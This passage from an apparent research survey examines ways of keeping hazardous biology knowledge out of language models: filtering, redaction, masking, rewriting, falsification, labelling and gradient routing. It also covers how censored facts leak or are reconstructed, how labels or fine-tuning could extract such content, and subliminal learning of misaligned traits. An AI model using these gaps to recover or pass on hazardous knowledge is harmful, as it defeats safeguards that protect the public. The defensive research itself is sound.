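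All of these classifiers look for tokens about medicine, but those may not be the tokens from which a model learns medicine. *Bergson* (2026) describes software for estimating how much each training token contributes to a particular ability. In one test, its developers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text that served as a proxy for hazardous material. They then repeated the training without the 10 percent of tokens that the software rated most influential. The model's loss on biology questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. A classifier with high recall could therefore leave much of a model's hazardous ability intact if the few tokens it missed were among the most influential.

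Filtering may also affect hazardous knowledge differently from medicine. Medicine is a broad subject, so removing it meant filtering out a large share of the corpus, while a dangerous method may take up 60 tokens in a few hundred documents. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend towards stronger effects in larger models could reverse. Their largest model is small by current standards, and a much more capable one might learn from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool puts in its prompt.

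### What developers have learned from redacting personal data

Developers have cut passages out of training text for years to protect people's privacy. When the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma, an open training corpus, it masked identifiers such as email addresses in documents that contained only a few, and dropped documents that contained many. This makes sense because a page with one address is usually about something else, while a page with hundreds may be little more than a list of people's details.

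Small gaps in the text seem to do little harm to training. In *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models* (2023), models trained on masked text reached about the same accuracy as models trained on the original text.

Removing only the hazardous passages gives patchier protection, because classifiers find some details much more easily than others. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that email addresses were comparatively easy to detect, while nearly half of location mentions stayed in the text. The detection tool also hid some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth. A filter for laboratory methods could similarly catch standard technical terms but miss a step written in everyday words.

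Masked details can also be partly recovered from context. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) covers attempts to reconstruct hidden personal details from the text before and after them, and notes that it is often hard to say where sensitive information begins and ends. *RedacBench* (2026), which tests how well language models redact text, focuses on meaning. It contains 514 documents, 8,053 labelled statements and 187 policies on what to keep secret. Statements are a better unit than words for hazardous text too, since an editor can delete every technical term in a paragraph and still leave its central claim.

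In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn details under a loss mask. They planted 100 invented private values, such as account numbers, in computer code, each in 100 documents. Their method masks any passage that an existing public model predicts poorly, on the theory that a model will have trouble predicting a secret it has never seen. They checked how many of the values the trained models could complete when given most of each one.

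| Treatment | Values recovered after fine-tuning | Values recovered after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 66% | 97% |
| Random masking | 66–80% | More than 90% |
| Surprise masking, strictest setting | 2% | 2% |

A loss mask can stop a model from memorizing a detail that it still reads. Random masking failed because it left each value exposed in many of the 100 documents containing it. Tyagi and colleagues point out that two methods can mask the same share of private tokens but protect them differently if one leaves every copy of a particular value visible.

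Detecting secrets by their unpredictability, as the team did, is less promising for hazardous science. A password is unpredictable to any model that wasn't trained on it, but a published laboratory method may be predictable to a model trained on the same journals. This approach worked poorly even for redacting personal information from ordinary text, where its best F1 score was 0.286, compared with 0.785 for a classifier trained for the task.

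A model that knows enough biology might be able to reconstruct a missing step in a laboratory method, because the method depends on facts about biology, whereas it can only guess an arbitrary string such as an account number it has never learned.

### Can a model work out what was cut?

Redaction can leave every step of a dangerous method in the training data, scattered across documents. Suppose 400 documents each describe the same five-step method, with one step per passage, and a classifier misses 5 percent of these passages at random. Each step then survives in about 20 documents, and about 90 documents keep at least one step, although almost certainly none keeps all five. If the developer instead deleted every document with at least one flagged passage, almost certainly none of the 400 would remain. Real misses are less random, since unusual wording can hide every passage in a document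 from the classifier, but deletion still gives the classifier several chances to catch each document.

How dangerous the remaining information is depends on whether a model can combine it. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion without any of the reasoning appearing in its prompt or answer. The reasoning may happen during training, or inside the network as it produces a reply.

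In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer facts that have been censored from its training data. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", which was Paris. No training example named Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. Across five hidden cities, the model gave the correct name 56 percent of the time. It could also answer questions that required another step, such as which food is common there.

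In another task, the team spread the evidence more thinly by training models on individual flips of a weighted coin. Telling a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities a model gave were enough to identify the coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models.

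The abilities were unreliable, however. Models often failed when the hidden pattern was more complicated, such as a mixture of two mathematical functions. The clues were also far more concentrated than they would be in a real corpus, with about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city and no irrelevant text between them. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning.

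In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later tried the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B. The model inferred almost nothing when they fine-tuned all its layers, but when they fine-tuned a single layer, it did well at inferring a function and moderately well at inferring a city. A search found no rerun of these tasks on a current frontier model.

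Wang and colleagues also found that, in most of their tasks, fine-tuning had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. In the city task, the model already knew a great deal about the real city and only had to connect a new name to it. A model that has never read about a dangerous method has no such concept, so inferring the method should be harder than these tasks suggest.

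A model can still generalize from what it has learned to related cases. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) mixed facts about invented things into the continued training of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The facts implied a family tree, because closely related things shared more properties, but no text described the tree. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it generalized the property more to that thing's closest relatives than to distant ones. Similarly, a model that learns that a technique works on one virus might infer that it works on a related virus, even if a filter has removed every passage about the second.

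In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, larger models made these inferences less strongly when the amount of text about the invented things stayed the same. The team suspects that large models can memorize the separate facts quickly and so have less need to find the pattern behind them. This result contrasts with GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but the tasks are different, and the two models may differ in much more than size. Models also made these inferences more strongly if they had first trained on more ordinary text, which suggests that a long pretraining run may partly offset the effect of size.

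Other tests measure whether models can combine facts they have already learned. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models learned simple relations during training, such as a < b and b < c, and then had to judge whether a < c. They mostly beat chance but were inconsistent. Strong recent models do better with familiar facts. Ryan Greenblatt's blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* shows models chaining two or three facts without writing down any steps.

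These tests all measure what a model can do without written reasoning. Current models can reason at length before answering, so a model that has learned the surrounding science may be able to make the inference then instead of during training. Rathi and Radford think this risk is partly offset because a model that has to work out dangerous biology step by step writes a lot of text, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it.

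### What the redacted Eastmere article still reveals

Even if the classifier works perfectly on the Eastmere article and a hidden marker replaces each of the 60 tokens in the technical paragraph, the other 940 tokens still contain several clues.

| What stays in the article | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| The university suspended work on a bird virus | Scientists tried to alter this virus, and may have succeeded |
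| The name of the university | Where to look for the scientists' papers |
| An official's alarm at the method | The method did something dangerous, and perhaps what |
| The inspectors' objections | What kind of equipment or safety measures the work involved |
| The 60 hidden markers | Where the sensitive passage was and how long it was |

Knowing that a method works can save a specialist from trying many that don't. For most other readers, these facts are ordinary local news that a town has good reason to want reported. The developer could also cut the official's quote and the inspectors' objections, but each cut removes more of what made the article worth keeping.

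These clues don't contain the method itself, so their value to an attacker depends on what else is available. If the classifier missed the laboratory's own paper, the model may have learned the method from it, and the article gives a user the right names to ask about. If the developer removed the paper too, the names can still lead a person, or a model with a search tool, to the copy on the web.

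## Can a hazardous document be rewritten so that only the danger is lost?

Rewriting can make a model less willing to help with harmful requests, but the main evidence comes from rewrites that deliberately kept the facts. When the facts themselves are dangerous, the rewriter has to leave some out. That worked well in an experiment with invented company records. A model trained on the rewrites answered no questions about private facts correctly, but it answered 25 percent of those about public facts correctly, compared with 32 percent for a model trained on the original records. It is still unclear whether this works for hazardous science. O'Brien and colleagues found that replacing dangerous facts with false ones did no better than deletion.

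These are three different aims, and they would do very different things to the technical paragraph in the Eastmere article.

| Aim | The rewritten paragraph | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Add context | Describes the method and explains why such work is dangerous | The method, with a warning |
| Leave out detail | Reports that scientists altered the virus, but not how | That the work took place |
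| Replace facts | Describes a method that would not work | A false method |

Leaving out detail resembles redaction, except that a rewriter can join the surrounding text so that nothing shows where the passage was. It can also reword an official's alarmed quote if the quote reveals too much. But the rewriter still has to recognize which details are dangerous, just as a classifier does.

### Adding context and keeping the facts

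Maini and colleagues scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They left pages that scored 0 unchanged and had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. The rewrites, called SafeWeb, total about 100 billion tokens. For pages that scored 4 or 5, a model wrote conversations in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant refuses and explains why. The team then turned these conversations into short articles with a moral lesson.

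For each SafeWeb page, the pipeline randomly picked a format for middle-school students, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The rewriter had to keep the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

The team reached these rules by trial and error. They dropped an early prompt that asked for a summary "avoiding explicit details" because the summaries left out critical information. A later prompt told the model to "retain as much knowledge as possible", and the team asked GPT-4o how to change their prompts so that fewer facts were lost. Keeping the facts suits the example in their paper, a page about souvenir postcards of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, because a model should know that such things happened. The prompt they dropped might have been better for a page describing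 a laboratory method, since it asked the model to leave out explicit details.

To see what each kind of text contributed, Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals. The attack success rates below are for the models after the maths training.

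| Training data | Attack success rate | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest text and rewrites | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | Not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training on only the safest text made models more compliant with harmful requests than training on everything. Adding the rewrites lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral lessons lowered it by another 5.1. The paper credits moral lessons with the largest gain, but they produced the smallest of the three reductions. They were added last, so the experiment didn't measure their effect alone. Tagging unsafe text lowered the attack success rate further, to about 8 percent.

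The series also has no model trained on harmless pages rewritten in the same classroom style, so some of the improvement might come from training on a lot of patient explanation, whatever the subject.

### Why lower compliance doesn't mean less knowledge

An attack success rate measures how often a model goes along with a harmful request, not what the model knows. A model can refuse to explain a method it knows, and someone who removes the refusals then gets the method. The general tests, TriviaQA and MMLU, don't show what the models knew about hazardous biology either, because neither covers it. When the team added the rewrites, the score on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 34.6 to 33.0 percent. The MMLU score rose from 27.1 to 28.7 percent, but guessing would score 25 percent.

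The rewriter had instructions to keep the facts, so most of them probably survived. Maini and colleagues found that harmful phrases became much rarer after rewriting, but they searched for expressions such as "bomb attack" and "credit card fraud", and a clear account of how to alter a virus might contain none of these.

Their safety scale has a similar gap. It covers profanity, insults, adult themes, violence, extremism, risky advice and instructions for illegal acts, so a hazardous virology paper in neutral academic prose could score 0 and go into the corpus unchanged. If it scored 2, the pipeline would rewrite it as an explanation for twelve-year-olds.

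Making each sentence safe on its own doesn't help much when a document describes a method, because each step may be harmless until someone combines it with the others. Young (2026) raises the same problem for whole documents in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial could each pass review but be dangerous together.

Turning documents scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues and moral articles probably removes more knowledge than the rewriting does. In the dialogues, the user may name a dangerous method, but the assistant declines to describe it. The articles focus on the principle behind the refusal. Maini and colleagues designed this step to change behaviour and did not measure its effect on knowledge, but it may be the part of their work that applies best to hazardous science.

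In outside testing, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the project's models trained on raw and filtered text, but not one trained on the rewrites, so its resistance to their attacks is unknown.

### Leaving out the dangerous details

The closest evidence for this aim comes from privacy research at Google DeepMind. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, describe rewriting as a search for a new version y of each document x:

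Make Δ(x, y) as small as possible, subject to h(y) = 1

Here h(y) is 1 if the new version passes a test, such as containing no private information, and Δ measures how much it differs from the original. Both are hard to get right for hazardous science, because the test has to detect a dangerous method in any wording and the distance should measure lost facts rather than changed words.

Jiang and colleagues generated 10,000 descriptions of invented companies, each naming the current and incoming chief executives. They treated only the incoming executive's details as private. They then fine-tuned small Gemini models on three versions of the data and asked the models about the companies.

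| Training data | Accuracy on public facts | Accuracy on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by a commercial detection tool | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The detection tool hid every name it recognized, whether private or not. The rewriter could tell names apart by each person's role. Rewriting hazardous text requires the same kind of judgement, because a virology paper may use the same technical terms in a harmless summary of earlier work and in the dangerous part of its method.

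Removing private facts from the company records was easy because each fact sat in a labelled field, and nobody could work out a missing name from the rest of the record. Laboratory details are harder to remove because they are often spread through a paper, and a model may be able to infer a missing one.

In a larger test on more than 20,000 sentences with private details of 108 kinds, the rewriter caught 99 percent of the details with 80 percent precision, while the detection tool caught 53 percent. Smaller models caught nearly as many as the rewriter but changed more harmless numbers. Fine-tuning one of them, Gemini Flash 8B, on 10,000 examples made it better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer could presumably do the same for hazardous passages, given enough examples with the dangerous details marked. The expert-chosen examples in *Deep Ignorance* are whole papers, so someone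 would first have to mark the dangerous details in them.

Jiang and colleagues also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan to remove abuse. Average toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below that of ordinary conversations written by the same model. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned messages scored 92 percent on a quiz about facts from the originals. With a similar goal, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, guide a model to find toxic passages and rewrite them without changing their meaning. A developer removing abuse wants to keep the facts, but if the facts in those 4chan messages had been steps in a dangerous method, a score of 92 percent would have meant the rewriting had failed.

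### Rewriting while the model trains

Most projects rewrite their documents before training begins. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, rewrite them during training, in pieces of 128 tokens. The model being trained reads the original version of the earlier text, even if it is unsafe, and a stronger model writes a safe version of the next piece for it to learn to produce. The team wanted the model to practise turning away from unsafe text, which it can't do if every document is safe from the start.

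They trained the rewriter with rewards. For a safe piece, it earned 1 for copying the text exactly and 0 otherwise. For an unsafe piece, the reward was:

Reward = ½ × (quality judgement + safety judgement)

Another model made both judgements. The finished rewriter left about 98 percent of the tokens in safe pieces unchanged and kept about 63 percent of those in unsafe ones. The reward doesn't specify which facts should go, so if the judge doesn't classify a laboratory step as unsafe, the reward doesn't train the rewriter to remove it.

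The team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text chosen for its unsafe content. Training on the rewritten pieces raised the average safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 but barely improved quality. A judge preferred the new model's writing to an existing Llama model's in 1.6 percent of comparisons, against 1.3 percent for ordinary training. In the version with the best safety score, 97.5, a judge also chose between each rewrite and the trained model's own attempt. That version won 32.4 percent of the quality comparisons.

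The safety tests mostly concern toxic language, so they don't measure dangerous knowledge. A broken model can also get a high safety score. When Tan and colleagues trained one model on its own output without a judge, it ended up producing meaningless but safe strings of words.

For a dangerous fact, this method has much the same weakness as loss masking. Suppose the rewriter changes the piece of the Eastmere article that contains the technical paragraph. The model doesn't learn to write the original paragraph at that step, but the paragraph is still in its context when training moves on to the next piece. Rathi and Radford found that knowledge came back faster after masking than after removal. To keep the fact out of the model, a developer would have to clean the earlier text as well, but that would remove the model's practice in turning back from unsafe openings.

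### The missing experiment

Maini and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues all leave open what happens to hazardous knowledge when a rewriter strips the operational detail from scientific papers. The tools for finding out exist. A team could take the biology papers that the *Deep Ignorance* filter flags and train the same model on several versions of the corpus:

- the original papers
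- harmless text of the same length in place of the papers
- the papers with the dangerous passages blanked out
- the papers rewritten with context and all their facts
- the papers rewritten without operational detail

WMDP-Bio would measure how much hazardous knowledge each model had, and a test of ordinary virology would measure how much harmless knowledge the rewriting had preserved. Fine-tuning the models on the original papers would then show how quickly the hazardous knowledge returned. Rewriting the papers without the hazardous detail would be worth the extra effort if the resulting model scored almost as low as the deletion model on WMDP-Bio and clearly higher on ordinary virology.

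A developer can use less compute by checking the rewrites before training anything. O'Brien and colleagues asked a model biology questions with and without a paper's abstract, and the same test would work with a rewrite in place of the abstract. If the model answers no better with the rewrite than without it, the rewrite has lost the details that those questions cover. This is a stricter check than asking another model whether the text looks safe.

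### Replacing facts with false ones

A model that has learned a false version of a dangerous method might be harder to teach the true one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this alongside their strong filter. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet falsify 24,453 biology papers in two ways.

In the subtle version, Claude changed numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and chemicals, so that the text would still seem plausible to a non-expert. In the gross version, it kept the subject of each paragraph and replaced the facts with scrambled school biology. In the example in the prompt for this version, the anthrax bacterium becomes a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

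The team mixed the falsified papers into the annealing data. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed slightly slower to learn hazardous biology during fine-tuning attacks. Otherwise, adding the papers did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, because researchers at Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents. They tentatively offer two explanations. The false papers were still full of biological language, which may have tuned the models to the subject and helped them pick likely answers without having learned the facts. Claude also falsified each paper separately, so the errors didn't agree from one paper to the next and may have given the models no consistent false account to learn.

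The instructions may also have contributed. For the subtle version, Claude had to leave common knowledge unchanged and alter only material at college level or above, so those papers still contained plenty of true biology.

The same team tried using falsehoods to defend against harmful requests in general. They took answers that complied with such requests, had Claude make the instructions plausible but wrong, and trained two of the *Safety Pretraining* models on the results. This was also largely ineffective.

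The result also suggests that tests of rewrites with the dangerous detail removed could mislead. Such rewrites would also be full of biological language, so training on them might raise a model's test score without teaching it any dangerous method. A fair comparison would include a model trained on the same amount of harmless biology.

Even if falsification worked, a nurse or a student who asks about a virus could get a confident answer that the developer had deliberately made wrong, a risk that deletion doesn't create. Someone would also need to check that the false method was harmless, which takes nearly as much expertise as recognizing the true one.

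### How many dangerous details get through?

If a rewriter sometimes leaves the method in, the model is exposed to it as often as if that same fraction of flagged documents had been kept unedited and the rest dropped. In the earlier example, the classifier misses 20 of the 400 documents on the Eastmere method. If the rewriter fails on 1 percent of the other 380, the method appears about 24 times in one pass. If it fails on 10 percent, the method appears 58 times. A rewriter designed to keep every fact leaves the method in all 400 documents.

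The 99 percent recall that Jiang and colleagues measured would be excellent here, but most of the private details involved were numbers in a standard format, which laboratory methods don't have. The failures are also unlikely to be random, because a rewriter that misses a dangerous technique in one paper will probably miss it in the next.

Rewriting a hazardous document may make the remaining facts easier to learn, for example by turning a dense paper into a lecture with definitions, examples and a clear order. When O'Brien and colleagues built their hazard classifier, they needed examples in other styles, so they had a Llama model rewrite biology papers as lectures, articles and exams. The lectures and articles kept the technical terms and numbers. A classifier trained on these examples has a better chance of catching dangerous details in rewritten text, though it might still miss them in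 a chat between two schoolchildren, which is one of the SafeWeb formats.

### Refusals and inventions

Some models refuse to rewrite the worst text. Tan and colleagues had to fine-tune their Llama model because it refused to rewrite unsafe passages. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o because it refused less often. GPT-4o mini still refused some toxic texts, which were removed from the dataset. The paper also notes that some toxic texts have no harmless version with the same meaning.

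A developer can delete any document that the model refuses to rewrite, which is safe enough, but refusals tend to depend on how alarming a text sounds. The model may refuse to rewrite a furious rant and yet carefully rewrite a calm description of a dangerous technique.

Rewriters also make things up. The Nemotron-CC team suspected that their rewriter did this but never checked. When Jiang and colleagues used a model to remove private details from code, it occasionally replaced an ordinary variable name with a placeholder, which can break a program. A rewriter filling a gap in a scientific paper may write a plausible but false sentence. A safety check won't catch it, because false statements can be safe. Tan and colleagues found that training for safety did not by itself make a model more factual.

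Worse, a rewriter can add accurate details, as ReWire's model did with its spreadsheet instructions. Asking it to explain why a technique is dangerous invites such additions. If the Eastmere article mentions an altered virus without giving details, the rewriter might supply the alteration that worries inspectors most. Choosing a rewriter is therefore difficult, because a small model may not recognize the dangerous detail, while a large one has learned more that it could add. Using a model trained on filtered biology data could prevent these additions, but such a model would probably be poor at spotting what to remove.

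Rewriting also creates a security problem. If a developer stores the originals with their rewrites, an attacker who obtained both could compare them to find exactly which details the developer considered dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered documents private as a precaution, and these pairs would need at least as much protection.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

A model that rewrites documents can leave traces of its own preferences and behaviour in text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned the same model on those numbers, without the instruction, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

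Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a model's paraphrases can also pass on its preferences to a model trained on them. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects many times. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these and compared it with a version trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction.

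The preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and the one for eagles by 11. Elephants and wolves gained only two or three points, and the result for owls was too uncertain to count. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for them still rose by 18 points. Checking the meaning of a rewrite therefore doesn't show whether it also carries a trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the paraphrase experiment with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from the same family as SafeWeb's rewriter. In all these experiments, though, the model that wrote the text and the model that learned from it started out identical. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both come from the same model. Maini and colleagues trained a model from scratch on text from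 a Llama model, so their risk was probably much lower. The risk would be higher for a developer who used a partly trained model to rewrite its own annealing data.

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a rewriter from a different model family. Gisler and colleagues also suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Their experiments cover only a liking for animals. This research shows models passing on propensities, and nothing in it suggests that paraphrases on unrelated topics could transmit a laboratory method.

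### What does it cost?

A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token that it reads or writes, by the estimate O'Brien and colleagues use. If P is the number of parameters, the cost of rewriting is:

Operations = 2 × P × (tokens read + tokens written)

An 8-billion-parameter rewriter would need 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to read a billion tokens and write a billion. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 2.8 × 10²⁰. Nguyen and colleagues used about 880 hours on an H100 processor for each billion tokens that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter produced. If the time falls in proportion to size, the smaller model would take about 100 hours. At $5 an hour, roughly the price implied by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for a slightly newer processor, each billion tokens would cost about $500 with the smaller model and $4,400 with the larger one.

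The computation needed for rewriting depends on the share of the corpus that gets flagged. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged around 47 billion of 550 billion training tokens, if flagged documents are of average length. Rewriting them all with an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 5 percent to the training computation. With the classifier threshold set at 0.5, the flagged text falls to about 6 billion tokens and the added computation to 0.6 percent. Scientific papers are longer than most web pages, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

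Rewriting takes much more computation relative to training when the model being trained is small. Producing SafeWeb's 100 billion tokens took about as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 310 billion tokens, assuming that the originals were about as long as the rewrites. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting takes at most about a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and generating text takes about two, so their estimate is right for the writing alone when the rewriter is as large as the model being trained. Including the computation needed to read the originals doubles it. But a developer only has to rewrite the corpus once and can then use it to train many models.

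Checking the rewrites costs extra. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to compare each original with its rewrite would double the bill. Having biologists read even one rewrite in a thousand would be far more expensive. If flagged documents average 1,000 tokens, the 47 billion flagged tokens make up 47 million documents, and the biologists would have to read 47,000 rewrites.

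## Can flagged text stay in training if it is labelled or confined to a removable part of the model?

Labelling can make a model much less likely to write harmful text, but the model still learns what the labelled documents contain. Labelling is therefore better for preventing unwanted behaviour than for withholding dangerous knowledge, and better for models kept on a company's own servers than for models anyone can download. Confinement stores much of what a model learns from flagged text in parameters that the developer can later delete. In small experiments, it suppressed knowledge of a subject about as well as deleting the documents did, and better when many of the documents were unlabelled. The developer can also keep the full model from the same training run for trusted users.

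### How a label steers a model

A developer can label flagged text with a marker and train on it as usual. The model learns what sort of text goes with the marker. The developer then steers the finished model away from writing that sort of text, for example by starting every reply with a marker for good text.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested conditional training on models with 124 million parameters. They scored every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When the model's output began with the good marker, its average toxicity was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Deleting the worst documents also reduced toxicity, but in parallel tests on personal data and code style, deletion reduced general ability more than labelling did.

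The markers worked best when the model saw them throughout training. In the test on personal data, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. Even with the best models, an automated attacker kept finding prompts that drew out worse text over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

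In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) put a plain-English label such as "This is a toxic post" before most of the toxic passages in the corpus, and a corresponding non-toxic label before most of the clearly harmless ones. They then generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. Starting the prompt with the non-toxic label cut this probability by 61 percent on average, while replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones before training cut it by 17 percent. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5 and 19.6 percent.

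The labels gave the developer a way to control the model. But when the prompt didn't include the sentence, most of the benefit disappeared and the model was still fairly toxic.

### A tag to avoid while writing

Maini and colleagues steered their model without putting anything in the prompt. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at a random 5 percent of positions in unsafe training text, and never in safe text. The probability that the trained model assigns to the tag coming next therefore serves as a running warning about what it is writing.

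Their decoding rule, Safe Beam Search, uses that warning. Like ordinary beam search, it develops several possible replies at once and repeats these steps for each new token:

1. Extend each partial reply with several likely tokens.
2. For each extended reply, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining candidates.

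The rule ranks candidates against each other and always discards half, so some unsafe candidates survive when all of them are unsafe, and good text is lost over tiny differences when all of them are safe. It also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, because the model has to run one token ahead for every candidate instead of only for the few it keeps.

After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time against a model that had seen the tag during pretraining, and about 30 percent of the time against one that first saw it during instruction training. The second model had standard pretraining, which elsewhere in the paper means raw web text. If it also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, the timing of the tag explains only part of the gap. Inserting the tag in 5 percent of positions worked better than 3 or 10 percent.

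A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that the best time to start safety measures depends on the decoding rule. Starting them at the beginning of pretraining gave the safest results with Safe Beam Search, while starting them in the middle was safest with ordinary decoding.

### The labelled fact is still in the model

Labelling flagged text does not reduce the residual hazard. If a developer labels the Eastmere article, the model still trains on the technical paragraph at full weight. It therefore learns the method, though it may learn to produce such descriptions mainly after the label.

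The marker can even make the method easier to extract from the model. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label in a prompt makes their model write toxic text. A marker for hazardous biology might likewise help someone obtain that information.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the marker for flagged text in users' prompts and enforce a safe decoding rule. It could also relax these controls for approved researchers. Someone who downloads the model can add the marker, switch to ordinary decoding, or fine-tune the model until the marker no longer affects its output.

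These experiments measured what models tend to write, so they support labelling as a way to change those tendencies. They give weaker support to the idea that a model needs labelled bad text to recognize abuse. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested how well their models detected offensive posts. The model trained with plain-English labels scored 1.3 percent higher than the ordinary model, while the one trained with harmless text in place of the toxic passages scored 2.5 percent higher.

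### Sending flagged text to parameters that can be deleted

Confinement tries to control where in the network a model stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every document changes nearly all of the model's parameters. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes according to the document's label. In its simplest form, the method divides the parameters into a main part and a removable part:

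Change to main part = −η × (1 − h) × g(main)

Change to removable part = −η × g(removable)

Here g is the gradient for that part, η is the size of the training step, and h is 1 for flagged text and 0 for other text. A flagged document effectively has a weight of zero for the main part, while the removable part learns from it normally. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

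Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests by confining what it learned from forest stories to a removable part. Stories containing words such as "tree" made up 20 percent of the data. When all of these stories were labelled, deleting them was the safeguard that best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, routing the stories to the removable part worked better than deletion, but it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

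Routing can also affect how a model learns from unlabelled text, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the removable part has learned something about a subject, it helps the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, so the main part has less to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single number in the internal state of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

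A test on virology gave less clear results. The team routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text but by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so it damaged the whole model. After brief training on ordinary text to repair the damage and brief retraining on two biology documents, the increases were 0.18 on the hazardous text and 0.03 on the ordinary text, so the removal was selective but fairly small.

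### What happens to documents the classifier misses?

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. Text labelled as being about the unwanted subject updates only the removable parameters. For a sample of clearly harmless text, training switches the removable parameters off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model.

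The team tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

Leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7 percent

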